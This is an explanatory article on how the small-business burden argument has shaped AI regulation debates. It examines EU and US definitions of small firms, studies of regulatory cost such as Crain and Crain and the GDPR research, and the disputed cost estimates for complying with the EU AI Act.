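# How the small-business burden argument has shaped AI regulation debates

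## What is the small-business burden argument, and who counts as small?

The small-business burden argument is the claim that lawmakers should drop, narrow, delay or scale a rule because complying with it costs small firms proportionately more than large ones. The argument is decades older than AI law. In AI policy, people have made it in debates over proposals in the United States and Britain and over the EU AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets duties for those who build and use AI systems in the European Union. Some of them would prefer no AI rules at all, while others support the rules but want a version that a ten-person firm can manage to follow.

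A fairly typical example of the argument comes from a roundtable of start-up founders in New York in June 2026. Josh Schwartz, who runs Phaselaw, said it was becoming "nearly impossible" for an organisation to comply with every privacy law that applied to it. John Dearie, president of the Center for American Entrepreneurship, called a patchwork of 50 state standards confusing and dangerous. Dmitri Mirakyan, co-founder of Creed, said people were trying to "use regulation to create a wider barrier of entry". The American Innovators Network, a group that claims to give "little tech" a voice, sponsored the event, as Axios reported in *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech*. Participants discussed a single national AI standard as the remedy.

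Schwartz's example came from privacy law rather than AI law, and a national standard would spare both Microsoft and a team of six the 50-state patchwork. Neither point refutes the speakers, but their argument makes several claims in a sentence or two, and these are easier to judge separately.

### The steps

Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Complying with a rule has fixed costs, such as legal advice and paperwork, that a firm pays whatever its sales.
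2. A small firm spreads those costs over fewer sales.
3. Some small firms therefore leave the market, or never enter it.
4. Large firms pick up the customers and gain market share.
5. So the rule should be lighter.

A rule that costs every seller €100,000 a year would cost a firm with €1 million in annual sales 10% of its revenue, and a firm with €100 million 0.1%. More generally, if F is the fixed cost, v the extra compliance cost of each sale and q the number of sales, the compliance cost per sale is F/q + v, and only F/q shrinks as the firm grows.

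Step 1 fails where v is most of the cost. If a rule requires a person to review each automated decision, a firm that makes few decisions pays for few reviews. Step 2 can fail even when costs are fixed, because they are often fixed per product, not per company. A firm that sells 20 AI systems, each needing its own technical file, writes 20 files, so its burden depends on sales per system. Small firms can also buy compliance from an accountant or software supplier who spreads the work over hundreds of clients. The arithmetic above cannot show how steeply real costs fall with size, which has to be measured.

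Step 3 holds only if the cost is large compared with the other causes of failure among young companies. Losing 10% of revenue would put many firms out of business, but losing 0.5% would mostly be a nuisance. Step 3 also assumes that the rule doesn't help sales, but it might. A hospital that would never buy from an unknown supplier may do so once that supplier can show it has passed an assessment.

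Step 4 assumes that the departing firms' customers go to the giants and not to other small firms, and that compliance costs are a large part of what keeps the giants on top. At the New York roundtable, Mehdi Jamei, head of Veris AI, raised a different concern, that big companies might get the newest AI models first, and cutting paperwork would not fix that.

Step 5 is a different kind of judgement because it weighs the firms' costs against whatever the rule protects. A small car maker, for example, still has to make brakes that work. An uneven burden justifies an exemption only if small firms also cause less of the harm, or so little of it that the public can accept it, and speakers often leave this premise out.

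### Relief for small firms before AI

The US Congress's *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (1980) opens with findings that include most of the steps above. Congress found that uniform federal rules had in many cases put disproportionate "legal, accounting and consulting costs" on small businesses, that ignoring differences of scale had hurt competition and innovation, and that unnecessary regulations created barriers to entry. It also supplied the missing premise, though tentatively, saying that the problems behind the rules "may not have been caused by those smaller entities".

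The procedural remedy required a federal agency that proposed a rule to publish an analysis of the rule's effect on small entities and discuss alternatives that would still achieve the aims of the underlying statute. These alternatives included later deadlines or different requirements, simpler reporting, standards that set a result but not a method, and full or partial exemption.

Under the Act, an agency could skip the analysis by certifying that its rule would not have a "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities". The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, pointed out in its *Regulatory Flexibility Act* that the key terms still needed clarifying. The 1980 text also barred courts from reviewing whether agencies had complied. Congress has since amended the Act three times, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Regulatory Flexibility Act*,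 and the first of those amendments, in 1996, let small firms challenge agencies' compliance in court. The procedure binds only federal agencies, so a state legislature writing an AI law doesn't have to follow it.

In Europe, much of the early effort went into agreeing on who was small. The European Commission issued a common definition in 1996 and replaced it in 2003, and lawmakers then tied particular exemptions to size. The best-known example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It exempted organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping certain records, under conditions that small firms found too narrow, as Escobar and Mazilu (2025) recount in *Omnibus IV*. Members of the European Parliament still invoke the principle "think small first", most recently in the European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small "mid-cap" companies*.

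### What "lighter" can mean

People who reach step 5 may be asking for any of four things, and the 2026 amendments to the AI Act contain examples of each. One is lighter rules for small firms alone. Providers of high-risk systems, meaning AI in uses that the Act treats as dangerous to safety or rights, must draw up technical documentation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets smaller providers use a simplified form. This is a scaled duty, which lowers the cost of meeting the obligation, whereas a size exemption would remove the obligation.

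The burden argument can also lead to lighter rules for everybody. The original EU AI Act required all providers and users of AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI. EU legislators reported that this created a burden "particularly for smaller enterprises", and then softened the duty for every firm, including the largest.

The third request is delay. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, for firms of any size. The main reason was that the technical standards were not ready, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025). Still, ACT, a trade association for app developers, welcomed the amendments in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) as an answer to its members' complaint that the high-risk duties were "disproportionate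 for small companies". The last request is public help, which leaves the rule unchanged but has the state cover part of the cost through training, templates or priority places in a regulatory sandbox, where firms test products under a regulator's supervision.

Steps 1 to 4 describe a disadvantage relative to large firms, so they most directly support relief that large firms do not get. Cutting a fixed cost for everyone also narrows the gap. Halving the €100,000 cost in the earlier example would save the small firm 5% of its sales and the large firm 0.05%. But the public would also lose some protection against the large firm's products, for a saving that the large firm would hardly notice.

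### Who counts as small in law

The EU uses one definition of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) for all industries. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation concerning the definition of micro, small and medium-sized enterprises* (2003) combines a headcount limit with a financial ceiling, which a firm can meet on either turnover or balance sheet. The Commission's *Definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) added a class for firms that have outgrown the SME limits. Since July 2026, the AI Act has referred to both texts, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows. The same amendments extended some SME relief to small mid-caps.

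In the United States, the federal Small Business Administration (SBA) sets a separate size limit for each industry. The current limits go up to 1,500 workers or $47 million in revenue, and a firm must also be independent and not dominant in its field, according to CSIS's *What SBA's New Size Standards Could Mean for Small Businesses*.

| Category | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EU microenterprise | under 10 | turnover or balance sheet up to €2 million |
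| EU small enterprise | under 50 | turnover or balance sheet up to €10 million |
| EU SME (includes the two above) | under 250 | turnover up to €50 million or balance sheet up to €43 million |
| EU small mid-cap | under 750 | turnover up to €150 million or balance sheet up to €129 million |
| US custom programming firm | no limit | receipts up to $34 million (August 2026 proposal: $531 million) |
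| US software publisher | no limit (August 2026 proposal: 3,600) | receipts up to $47 million (August 2026 proposal: staff limit instead) |

The proposed American figures come from an SBA plan of August 2026. Thompson Hine's *SBA Proposes Massive Overhaul of Size Standards* (2026) summarises the plan for programming, and Mayer Brown's *SBA Proposes Major Overhaul of Small Business Size Standards for Federal Contracts* (2026) does so for software publishing. About 37,000 federal contractors would newly count as small. The agency reasoned that a firm with $500 million in receipts would not dominate a $20 billion market because it would hold only 2.5% of it. SmallGovCon's *SBA Proposes Monumental Changes to Small Business Size Standards (Part 1)* quotes this reasoning.

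These limits mainly determine which businesses may bid for reserved federal contracts and get SBA-backed loans. They also affect regulation, because the 1980 Act uses the same definition unless an agency adopts its own. Under the proposal, a software publisher with 3,500 employees would therefore count among the small entities whose burdens federal agencies have to analyse.

The EU's categories for smaller firms cover nearly all companies. Of 25.85 million companies in EUbusiness' count, 24.2 million are microenterprises and only 43,420 are large. About 38,000 of the large ones now fall in the small mid-cap class, which leaves some 5,400 firms, roughly one in 4,800, above every threshold. In November 2026 the Parliament approved a wider class for a package of other laws, with fewer than 1,000 employees and up to €200 million in turnover, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary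 round-up* (2026). The Council had yet to adopt it formally, and the AI Act's definition still refers to the 2025 text, which sets the limit at 750 employees.

Not all smaller firms welcomed the new enterprise category. La Rocca (2025), in *EU revises enterprise categories, SMEunited fears repercussions for SMEs*, reported that SMEunited, which represents crafts and small enterprises, warned that the category must not harm SMEs, especially the smallest, or reduce funding meant for them.

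A rule based only on headcount, such as an exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees, is the easiest to check but also the most likely to produce odd results. For example, it would exempt an AI company with 45 staff, sales of 100 million and a similarly large balance sheet, but not a café chain with 60 staff and sales of 2 million. Under the EU test, the café chain is an SME and the AI company is a small mid-cap. The AI company is not small under the current US limit for custom programming, but it would be under the proposed limit.

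Ownership also affects a firm's size under the EU definitions. When another company holds between 25% and 50% of a firm, the same percentage of that company's staff and finances is added to the firm's own. A start-up with 40 employees and a 30% shareholder that employs 2,000 people therefore counts as having 640 employees and is not an SME. If the shareholder is a venture capital fund, the Commission generally disregards the fund's figures and the start-up stays at 40. This exception was meant to encourage investment in young firms. A firm needs to pass only one of the two financial tests, so a laboratory with 200 staff, €20 million in sales and €1 billion of investors' money in the bank can be an SME in EU law.

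### Four kinds of small firm

A firm's duties under the AI Act depend as much on its role as on its size. A provider (usually called a developer in US state laws) develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in the course of its work. A system is high-risk if its use is on the Act's list, which includes recruitment and credit scoring, or if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one. Neither a firm's role nor a system's risk category depends on headcount, so "small business" in an AI debate can mean firms with very little in common.

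Most of Europe's microenterprises, if they use AI at all, buy it from a supplier, like a hairdresser with a booking chatbot or a builder with an AI invoicing tool. The EU AI Act calls such a business a deployer, and unless it uses something high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, the heaviest duties fall on its supplier. Providers of high-risk systems must supply instructions on what a system is for and how to use it properly. If lawmakers exempt providers from this kind of work, the businesses that buy the systems have to find out for themselves. A business can also become a provider without noticing, by commissioning its own hiring tool and using it under its own name.

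Steps 1 to 3 best fit the software SME that sells the hiring tool. It has to prepare the documentation and set up a quality management system, the written procedures that keep a product within the rules, before it earns anything from the product. It has 12 staff and four customers, so its F/q is large.

A venture-backed start-up may look identical on paper to another small business, but it expects to lose money for years, its investors can pay for a lawyer, and it plans to outgrow every threshold in the table. It fears the jump in obligations as it grows, which MEPs call a "cliff-edge". The European Commission has begun to treat such firms as a separate group. Its *Recommendation on the definition of innovative enterprises, innovative startups and innovative scaleups* (2026) describes an innovative startup as an independent, innovative firm with fewer than 100 employees, at most €10 million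 in turnover or assets and less than ten years of trading, and expressly distinguishes it from ordinary new businesses. The founders who spoke in New York all ran technology companies.

A model developer trains the general-purpose AI models that other firms build on. It can have few employees and still spend tens of millions on training, so €100,000 of paperwork adds very little to its costs. Its headcount also has almost no bearing on how widely its product is used or what people can do with it. This is one reason some lawmakers prefer a compute threshold for these developers, which covers only models trained with more than a set number of computing operations, whatever the firm's size.

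## Does regulation cost small firms proportionately more?

Whether a rule costs small firms proportionately more depends on whether its cost rises with the number of products, the number of customers or neither. Suppose three companies sell AI software and charge each customer €1,000 a year. The smallest has annual revenue of €2 million and one product, the middle one has €20 million and six products, and the largest has €2 billion and 400 products. A rule that costs every company €100,000 a year for legal advice and a compliance officer would take 5% of the smallest company's revenue, 0.5% of the middle one's and 0.005% of the largest's. A rule that costs €50,000 a year for each product would take 2.5%, 1.5% and 1%. A rule that costs €20 a year for each customer, because staff have to deal with individual complaints, would take 2% of revenue at all three.

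| Annual revenue | €100,000 per company | €50,000 per product | €20 per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | 5% of revenue | 2.5% | 2% |
| €20 million | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2% |
| €2 billion | 0.005% | 1% | 2% |

The company-wide rule costs the small firm a share of revenue 1,000 times as large as the large firm's. Under the per-product rule, the small firm's share is only 2.5 times as large, because it earns €2 million from each product while the large firm earns €5 million. A large firm with many niche products could easily pay the larger share. The per-customer rule costs every firm 2% of its revenue.

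Real laws mix these costs. Under the AI Act, technical documentation is a cost per system and quality management is a cost per company, so the burden on a high-risk provider falls somewhere between the first two columns. The amounts in euros are disputed separately. Economists often measure how the burden varies with firm size as the percentage change in cost per employee when a firm is 1% larger. This is −1 for a pure company-wide cost and 0 for a cost that grows in proportion to firm size.

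### The $10,585 figure

Some of the most widely quoted figures come from *The Impact of Regulatory Costs on Small Firms* (Crain and Crain, 2010), which was funded by the SBA's Office of Advocacy, the office that represents small firms inside the US government. The study estimated that federal rules cost $1.75 trillion in 2008. It estimated that firms with fewer than 20 employees paid $10,585 per employee, 36% more than the $7,755 paid by firms with 500 or more, and attributed the gap to fixed costs. Representative Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, used the small-firm figure to justify a relief bill, as Mandelbaum reported in *Questions on a Study of the Cost of Federal Regulation*.

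Most of the dispute has been about the total. More than 70% of it, $1.236 trillion, is the cost of "economic" regulation, such as import restrictions and labour law. Federal agencies had not counted that cost, so the Crains inferred it from a World Bank index of countries' "regulatory quality". Across 25 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, they calculated that each extra point on the index was associated with 9.4% more GDP per head. The United States scored 1.579, which was 0.921 below the 2.5 they took as the best possible score. They multiplied that shortfall by 9.4% and concluded that economic regulation cost the country 8.7% of its GDP.

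Aart Kraay, one of the economists who built the index, told them they had misread it. The index measures perceptions of how good a country's rules are, not how light they are, and Finland and Sweden rank above the United States. It also has no fixed maximum. In *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations*, the Congressional Research Service (2011) redid the calculation with Ireland's score, the highest that year, in place of the 2.5 and got $448 billion. It also ran a similar regression on somewhat different data and found no discernible effect of the index on GDP.

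Irons and Green (2011) reexamined the original data in *Flaws call for rejecting Crain and Crain model*, a paper for the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank. Missing data had excluded 92 of the 210 possible observations, including all of those for 2008. Once they filled most of the gaps, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The model also implied that more schooling makes a country poorer, an implausible result for a growth model.

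The Crains replied that the index does track how strict regulation is in practice, and that they needed the cost of all rules, which a comparison with another country could not give them. The Office of Advocacy later complained that people had publicly presented theoretical estimates "as verifiable facts". The Center for Progressive Reform's *The SBA's Office of Advocacy Criticism of Its 'Crain and Crain' Report* called this complaint too little and too late. The office still cites very large totals. In November 2025 its chief counsel, Casey Mulligan (2025), told a Senate committee that the Biden administration's rules are usually said to cost $1.8 trillion, but that "almost $6 trillion" would be more accurate.

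Whether small firms pay more than large ones still depends on how the Crains divided each category of cost between the two groups.

| Type of rule | Cost per employee, under 20 staff | Cost per employee, 500+ staff | How the Crains split the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | $4,120 | $5,835 | by payroll, after moving the cost of rules that exempt small firms onto larger ones |
| Environmental | $4,101 | $883 | regression on 1992 data from manufacturers |
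| Tax paperwork | $1,584 | $517 | by legal form, with all sole proprietors counted as small |
| Workplace safety and homeland security | $781 | $520 | assumption that small firms pay 20% more than mid-sized ones, and large firms 20% less |
| All | $10,585 | $7,755 | |

Small firms' regulatory costs per employee are $2,830 higher than large firms', and the difference in environmental costs alone is $3,218. Without environmental rules, small firms would pay about 6% less per employee than large ones. In services, the category that includes software companies, small firms already pay less, at $7,106 per employee compared with $7,815 for large firms.

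The estimated gap in environmental costs between small and large firms comes from a single regression with 208 observations of manufacturers' spending on pollution control. It gave a slope of −0.43, roughly halfway between a fixed cost per company and a cost proportional to size. But the standard error was 0.24, so the data are consistent with anything from about −0.9 to zero. Sixteen years later, the Crains applied the slope to other industries, including mines and power companies.

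The critics' main objection, that the cost of economic regulation was overestimated, implies a wider gap between small and large firms, because economic regulation is the one category in which large firms pay more. If it cost $448 billion and everything else stayed the same, small firms would pay about twice as much per employee as large ones, instead of 36% more. A ratio that changes this much with an estimate unrelated to a particular rule is not much use for judging that rule. The ratio also includes costs such as chimney filters, which have very little in common with a technical file for hiring software.

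### What firms spend on compliance staff

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured the wages that American firms pay people to comply with government rules. They calculated the share of each workplace's wages spent on compliance by combining records of the occupations it employs with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. A far larger share of a safety inspector's salary counts as compliance than of a salesperson's. They estimated that compliance took up an average of between 1.34% and 3.33% of wages from 2002 to 2014, and totaled $239 billion in 2014.

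In the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Trebbi and Zhang report that the share rises with firm size up to around 500 employees and then declines. At its peak, the share is 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. The largest firms' share is therefore about 25% higher than that of the smallest.

The share that firms spend on regulation rises with firm size up to 500 employees and then falls. This complicates the claim that small firms bear proportionately more of the cost, but it doesn't refute the fixed-cost model. *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, in The Regulatory Review, describes three forces that may shape this curve. Fixed costs help explain the fall beyond 500 employees. The rise may reflect rules that exempt the smallest firms or ask less of them, as well as uneven enforcement. The low figure for small firms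 is therefore partly a result of relief they already have. It doesn't show that they would cope without that relief, or that they are worse off than large firms under the current rules.

The measure probably misses part of what small firms spend, because it leaves out work bought from outside lawyers and accountants. Trebbi and colleagues answer that outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, according to industry surveys. But those are averages for whole industries, and a company of 12 people is much more likely than a bank to send its paperwork to an outside firm. The measure may also miss unpaid work by owners who fill in forms themselves.

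Payroll data also don't cover firms that closed or never opened. Chambers and McLaughlin, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, found that industries in which regulation grew tended to have fewer small firms afterwards, but found no significant link with the number of large firms. Something else may have driven both trends, but the finding is compatible with the payroll results, since the surviving small firms could have light burdens because those with heavy burdens have closed.

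If the American pattern holds in Europe, which can't be assumed, the heaviest burden would fall on firms of around 500 employees, which EU law classes as small mid-caps if they also meet the financial limits. This evidence therefore supports relief for those firms more strongly than for ten-person start-ups, even though the start-ups are the usual example.

### What happened after the GDPR

The later steps of the burden argument are that small firms lose customers, leave the market or never enter it. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. Like the AI Act, the GDPR is a Europe-wide technology law with heavy fines that also binds foreign companies serving Europeans.

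Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 of the world's top websites used for advertising, audience measurement and similar services. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. The websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and in an earlier draft Johnson and Shriver (2020) estimated that this raised market concentration by 17%. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained market share.

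This is the best direct evidence that a technology rule can shift business from small firms to giants, though it is weaker evidence that compliance costs were the reason. In a 2020 presentation, Johnson and colleagues suggested that large vendors may have more resources for compliance, or that websites may prefer them because their products are better. Cheaper compliance for small vendors would help only if the first explanation is right. A website that drops vendors to reduce its own legal risk may see an exempt vendor as riskier to keep. Buyers of AI systems could reason the same way.

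Johnson and colleagues also report that the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, although the effect persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators had scrutinised most. A shift lasting seven months can put a young company out of business, but it is a poor basis for predicting the structure of a market ten years later.

#### Investment in start-ups

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, examined whether investors had pulled back. The study later appeared in *Marketing Science*. According to the journal's publisher, INFORMS, the data came from two investment databases, Crunchbase and VentureXpert. They cover the period from more than two years before the EU adopted the law to almost a year after it took effect. The economists compared the change in EU deals with the change in the United States and the rest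 of the world. A DCI press release promoting the results, *GDPR data regulation hurts EU economic growth*, puts the shortfall at 26.1% in the number of monthly EU deals and 33.8% in the average amount raised per deal. The effects were strongest for ventures that were newer, relied on data or sold to consumers.

Estimates of the fall in EU venture investment after the GDPR measure it against the trend elsewhere, which people who cite them often leave out. According to MediaPost's *GDPR Chill*, EU investment was roughly flat from 2017 to 2018 while investment elsewhere rose by about 50%. If Europe was expected to match that growth, a flat year counts as a fall of one third. Attributing the whole shortfall to the GDPR assumes that European and American venture capital would otherwise have grown at the same pace, and 2018 was a very good year for American start-ups.

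Advocates have stated the finding more bluntly. *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, summarised the working paper as showing a fall of "more than 50 percent" since the law took effect. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, states that investment in small firms and start-ups "decreased by 36%", without mentioning a comparison group. The commentary also opposes senators' calls for AI licensing, which the original research did not address.

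The comparison is between start-ups in Europe and start-ups elsewhere, so it can't show that small firms suffered more than large ones. It is still relevant to AI start-ups, which tend to need a lot of data. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, reports that American investors became less likely to lead funding rounds in EU ventures or to fund them alone. If investors stay away because they find a foreign law hard to assess, reducing start-ups' paperwork may not bring them back.

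#### Apps and profits

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR. In the quarters after the law took effect, the number of new apps entering the store fell by half. The paper's model implied that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps in the long run.

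Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group of comparable apps unaffected by the law. They argued that other changes in the Play Store might explain the exits better and that the estimates were probably too high. The objection is serious because counts from before and after a date can't separate the GDPR's effect from that of other changes to the store around then. The study also counts apps rather than firms, so a single developer who withdraws a dozen abandoned apps is counted as a dozen exits. The Cato Institute's commentary misreports this result too, saying that app stores added nearly a third fewer apps. In the study, a third of existing apps left, and additions fell by half.

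Profits are a more direct measure of the burden that the argument describes. Frey and Presidente's *The GDPR effect* estimated each industry's exposure to the EU from the share of its output sold there, country by country, and tested whether more exposed firms did worse after the GDPR took effect in 2018. A Brazilian software company, for example, is assigned the exposure of the Brazilian software industry, regardless of its own sales to Europe. The data covered all sectors in 61 countries, according to VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*. Profits fell by 8% on average and sales by 2%, which suggests that most of the damage came from higher costs rather than lost customers.

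A 2022 working paper by Frey, Presidente and Chinchih Chen reported heavier losses from privacy regulation among small technology firms than among large ones, which is the comparison the burden argument needs. The size of the effect is less certain. *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), the published article, reports a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits and no fall in their sales. A loss of that size would hurt a company with thin margins but would rarely close a healthy one.

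Johnson (2024), who co-wrote the vendor study, reviewed five years of this research and concluded that the GDPR had reduced profits and venture funding, sped up exit and slowed entry. Most of the studies support that conclusion, but it is harder to apply them to AI rules. The GDPR binds nearly every organisation that holds personal data, while the AI Act's heaviest duties bind only providers of high-risk systems. The AI Act is therefore unlikely to affect the average European start-up as broadly as the GDPR did, but its effect on the few firms that sell hiring or credit-scoring tools could be larger than the average effects found in these studies.

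### Firms that stop at 49 employees

Relief for small firms gives them a reason to stay small. If a duty costs €30,000 a year and starts at 50 employees, a firm with 49 that hires one more person pays €30,000 on top of the new salary. Some owners will use contractors instead or not hire at all.

Many French labour laws start to apply at 50 employees, and firms bunch just below that number. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this bunching to estimate what the laws cost. Without a threshold, the number of firms should decline smoothly as size increases, so the surplus of firms just under 50 and the shortage just above it show how much growth owners will give up to avoid the rules. From data on French firms between 1995 and 2007, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% variable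 tax on labour. Such a tax grows with the workforce, so large firms don't escape it through scale.

In an earlier version of the paper, Garicano and colleagues estimated the loss to the French economy at less than 1% of GDP if wages could adjust freely, and more than 5% if wages could not fall. Workers lost most, large firms also lost, and small firms were the main winners. Small firms avoid the duties, and presumably find it easier to recruit when firms near the limit have stopped hiring.

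AI rules may produce less bunching just below size thresholds than French labour law. The cost of the labour laws rises with each person hired, whereas an AI company can multiply its sales without hiring many people. A limit on turnover would matter more to such a company, though staying under it would probably cost more in lost sales than it saved on paperwork. The EU's small mid-cap class raises the limit for some AI Act relief from 250 employees to 750, and far fewer firms are close enough to the higher limit to have a reason to stay below it.

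## Where do the AI Act's cost figures for small firms come from?

Nobody has yet paid the full cost of the AI Act's high-risk rules, because the main duties do not apply until December 2027. Lobbyists, journalists and officials have nevertheless quoted exact euro amounts since 2021. Most of these come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which CEPS, a Brussels think tank, produced for the Commission with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The study calculated what it would cost to meet the planned requirements and, separately, what it would cost a provider to prove that it had met them.

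### A €170,000 system and a 100-person firm

The often-quoted 17% is the yearly cost of meeting the requirements for a hypothetical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. Renda and colleagues listed the tasks involved, took the time for each from German government tables and got 20,581 minutes of work. At €32 an hour, that comes to €10,977. They added €500 for data, €5,000 for security testing and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time, which brought the total to €29,277, or 17.2% of €170,000. Those three additions make up nearly two thirds of the total. The figure is for a firm that does none of this work already. After allowing for existing practice, Renda and colleagues expected the cost to be about €18,600, or 11%, by 2025.

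The figures for proving compliance rest on narrower evidence. Koen Cobbaert, a health-software specialist at Philips, described a firm with 100 employees that puts one medical device on the market and has no quality management system. Renda and colleagues showed the estimates to a workshop, where six of the 11 respondents considered them the most realistic.

| Item | Cost to a 100-person firm |
|---|---|
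| Setting up the quality management system | €80,100 to €160,100 |
| Training staff and documenting the system | €4,800 |
| Outside audit of the system | €32,550 to €65,100 |
| Information security system, including audit | €62,550 |
| Documentation and outside review of one product | €13,000 to €37,500 |
| **Total to start** | **€193,000 to €330,050** |
| One full-time employee, each year | €62,400 |
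| Outside audit, each year | €9,000 |

The quality management system itself accounts for less than half of the €193,000 to €330,000 that people usually quote as its cost.

To estimate costs for smaller firms, Renda and colleagues assumed that half of the set-up and audit costs were fixed and that the other half rose with headcount. They treated the €71,400 a year as entirely fixed. A firm with 50 employees would then pay between €216,000 and €319,000 in its first year, and a 12-person firm that sells hiring software would pay between €179,000 and €256,000. The 12-person firm has 12% of the staff in Cobbaert's example and would pay about two thirds as much, but only because of the fixed costs that Renda and colleagues assumed. The estimates are therefore not evidence that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms.

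### How the numbers grew

A few months later, the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, published its own analysis, Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe*. Mueller concluded that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller's accompanying press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added that a small business with €10 million in turnover would face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits.

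The €400,000 figure is the top of Cobbaert's range (€330,050) plus a year's upkeep (€71,400), which comes to €401,450. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS objected that the original numbers were "actually different" and that the Center had probably just added them together. The objection is weak because Renda and colleagues give the same sum as the upper end of a first-year range that starts at €264,400. The real problem is that Mueller applied the figure to a different kind of firm. The press release describes a "typical" small or mid-sized business that "deploys" a high-risk system, whereas Cobbaert described a provider with 100 staff, starting from nothing, in the most expensive case. The Act does not require deployers to have a quality management system.

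A €400,000 cost equals 40% of profits only if the firm earns €1 million, a 10% margin on its €10 million turnover. Using the study's range for 50 employees, the share would be 22% to 32%, and only in the first year. In the second year the firm would pay €71,400, or about 7% of the same profits. A firm with a thinner margin would lose a larger share of its profits.

The 20% fall in investment seems to restate the 17% figure. According to Tech Monitor, Mueller predicted €10.9 billion in lost investment, and the press release gives the same amount as the yearly compliance cost in 2025. If these were two separate losses, the match would have to be a coincidence.

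### Which assumption produces €31 billion?

Renda and colleagues divided forecasts of AI spending in Europe by €170,000 to estimate the number of systems, then multiplied by €29,277. Their highest yearly totals for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion. These totals assume that every AI system in Europe is high-risk. The table below shows how the sum changes when one or more assumptions change.

| Assumptions | Total, 2021 to 2025 |
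|---|---|
| Every system pays, fast market growth, no work already done | €31.3 billion |
| As above, but firms already do part of the work | €24.2 billion |
| As in the top row, but with slow market growth | €13.6 billion |
| As in the top row, but 35% of systems are high-risk | €11.0 billion |
| As in the top row, but 10% of systems are high-risk | €3.1 billion |
| 10% are high-risk and firms already do part of the work | €2.4 billion |
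| The same, plus the cost of certification | €4.4 billion |

The cost estimate depends far more on the share of AI systems counted as high-risk than on anything else. Cutting that share to 10% lowers the estimate by nine tenths, while allowing for existing practice lowers it by less than a quarter.

The 35% comes from Mueller, who told Tech Monitor that sectors with high-risk uses make up as much as 35% of the European economy and called the Commission's 10% arbitrary. CEPS replied that the Act covers particular applications, not whole sectors. In education, for instance, it covers systems that assess students or decide admissions, but not timetable planners. CEPS is right about the law. Even with Mueller's 35%, the cost comes to €11 billion rather than €31 billion.

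Mueller had a point about the 10%, though. Renda and colleagues wrote that the proportion was unknown, and the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) gave only a range of 5% to 15%. The best later check is the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets* (2026), which used a language model and legal reviewers to classify 628 German AI start-ups from their public descriptions. Of the 559 that the researchers could classify, 142 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk product. They counted each start-up by its riskiest product, so the share of systems that are high-risk is probably lower, and start-ups are not the whole market. If a quarter of all AI spending were on high-risk systems, the total cost after allowing for existing work would be about €6 billion.

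CEPS's lower total has weaknesses too. Renda and colleagues describe the €29,277 as an annual cost but apply it only to systems bought that year, so the cost of a system used for four years is counted only once. The allowance for existing practice is estimated from how much data each industry uses, and it assumes, again without observed evidence, that the best-prepared industries would avoid half the cost.

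### Do small firms already have a quality management system?

The Commission dismissed the €400,000 figure as a "truly exceptional case". An official told Tech Monitor that most of the companies concerned already came under product safety law and had quality management systems, so these would cost them nothing extra. Mueller answered that this would only confirm the law favoured established firms. He suggested that the Commission reimburse companies if it believed they would have no such costs. The Commission pointed to its existing support programmes.

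The official's argument works for makers of medical devices and machinery, but much less well for the firm selling hiring software, which no product safety law has ever covered. Renda and colleagues expected small and medium-sized firms to be less likely to have a system in place. For those that do, they estimated a first-year cost of €159,000 to €202,000 at 50 employees. That includes €62,400 for a full-time compliance employee, although they write that such firms can't distinguish this cost from normal business. Without it, the range is about €97,000 to €140,000.

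The Commission also argued that firms have to make their products accurate and robust anyway. Mueller asked why, in that case, the law was needed. The official replied that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' good will. Both positions are reasonable. A law that costs careful firms very little can still be worth having because of careless ones, but its total cost then includes what the careless firms spend to comply.

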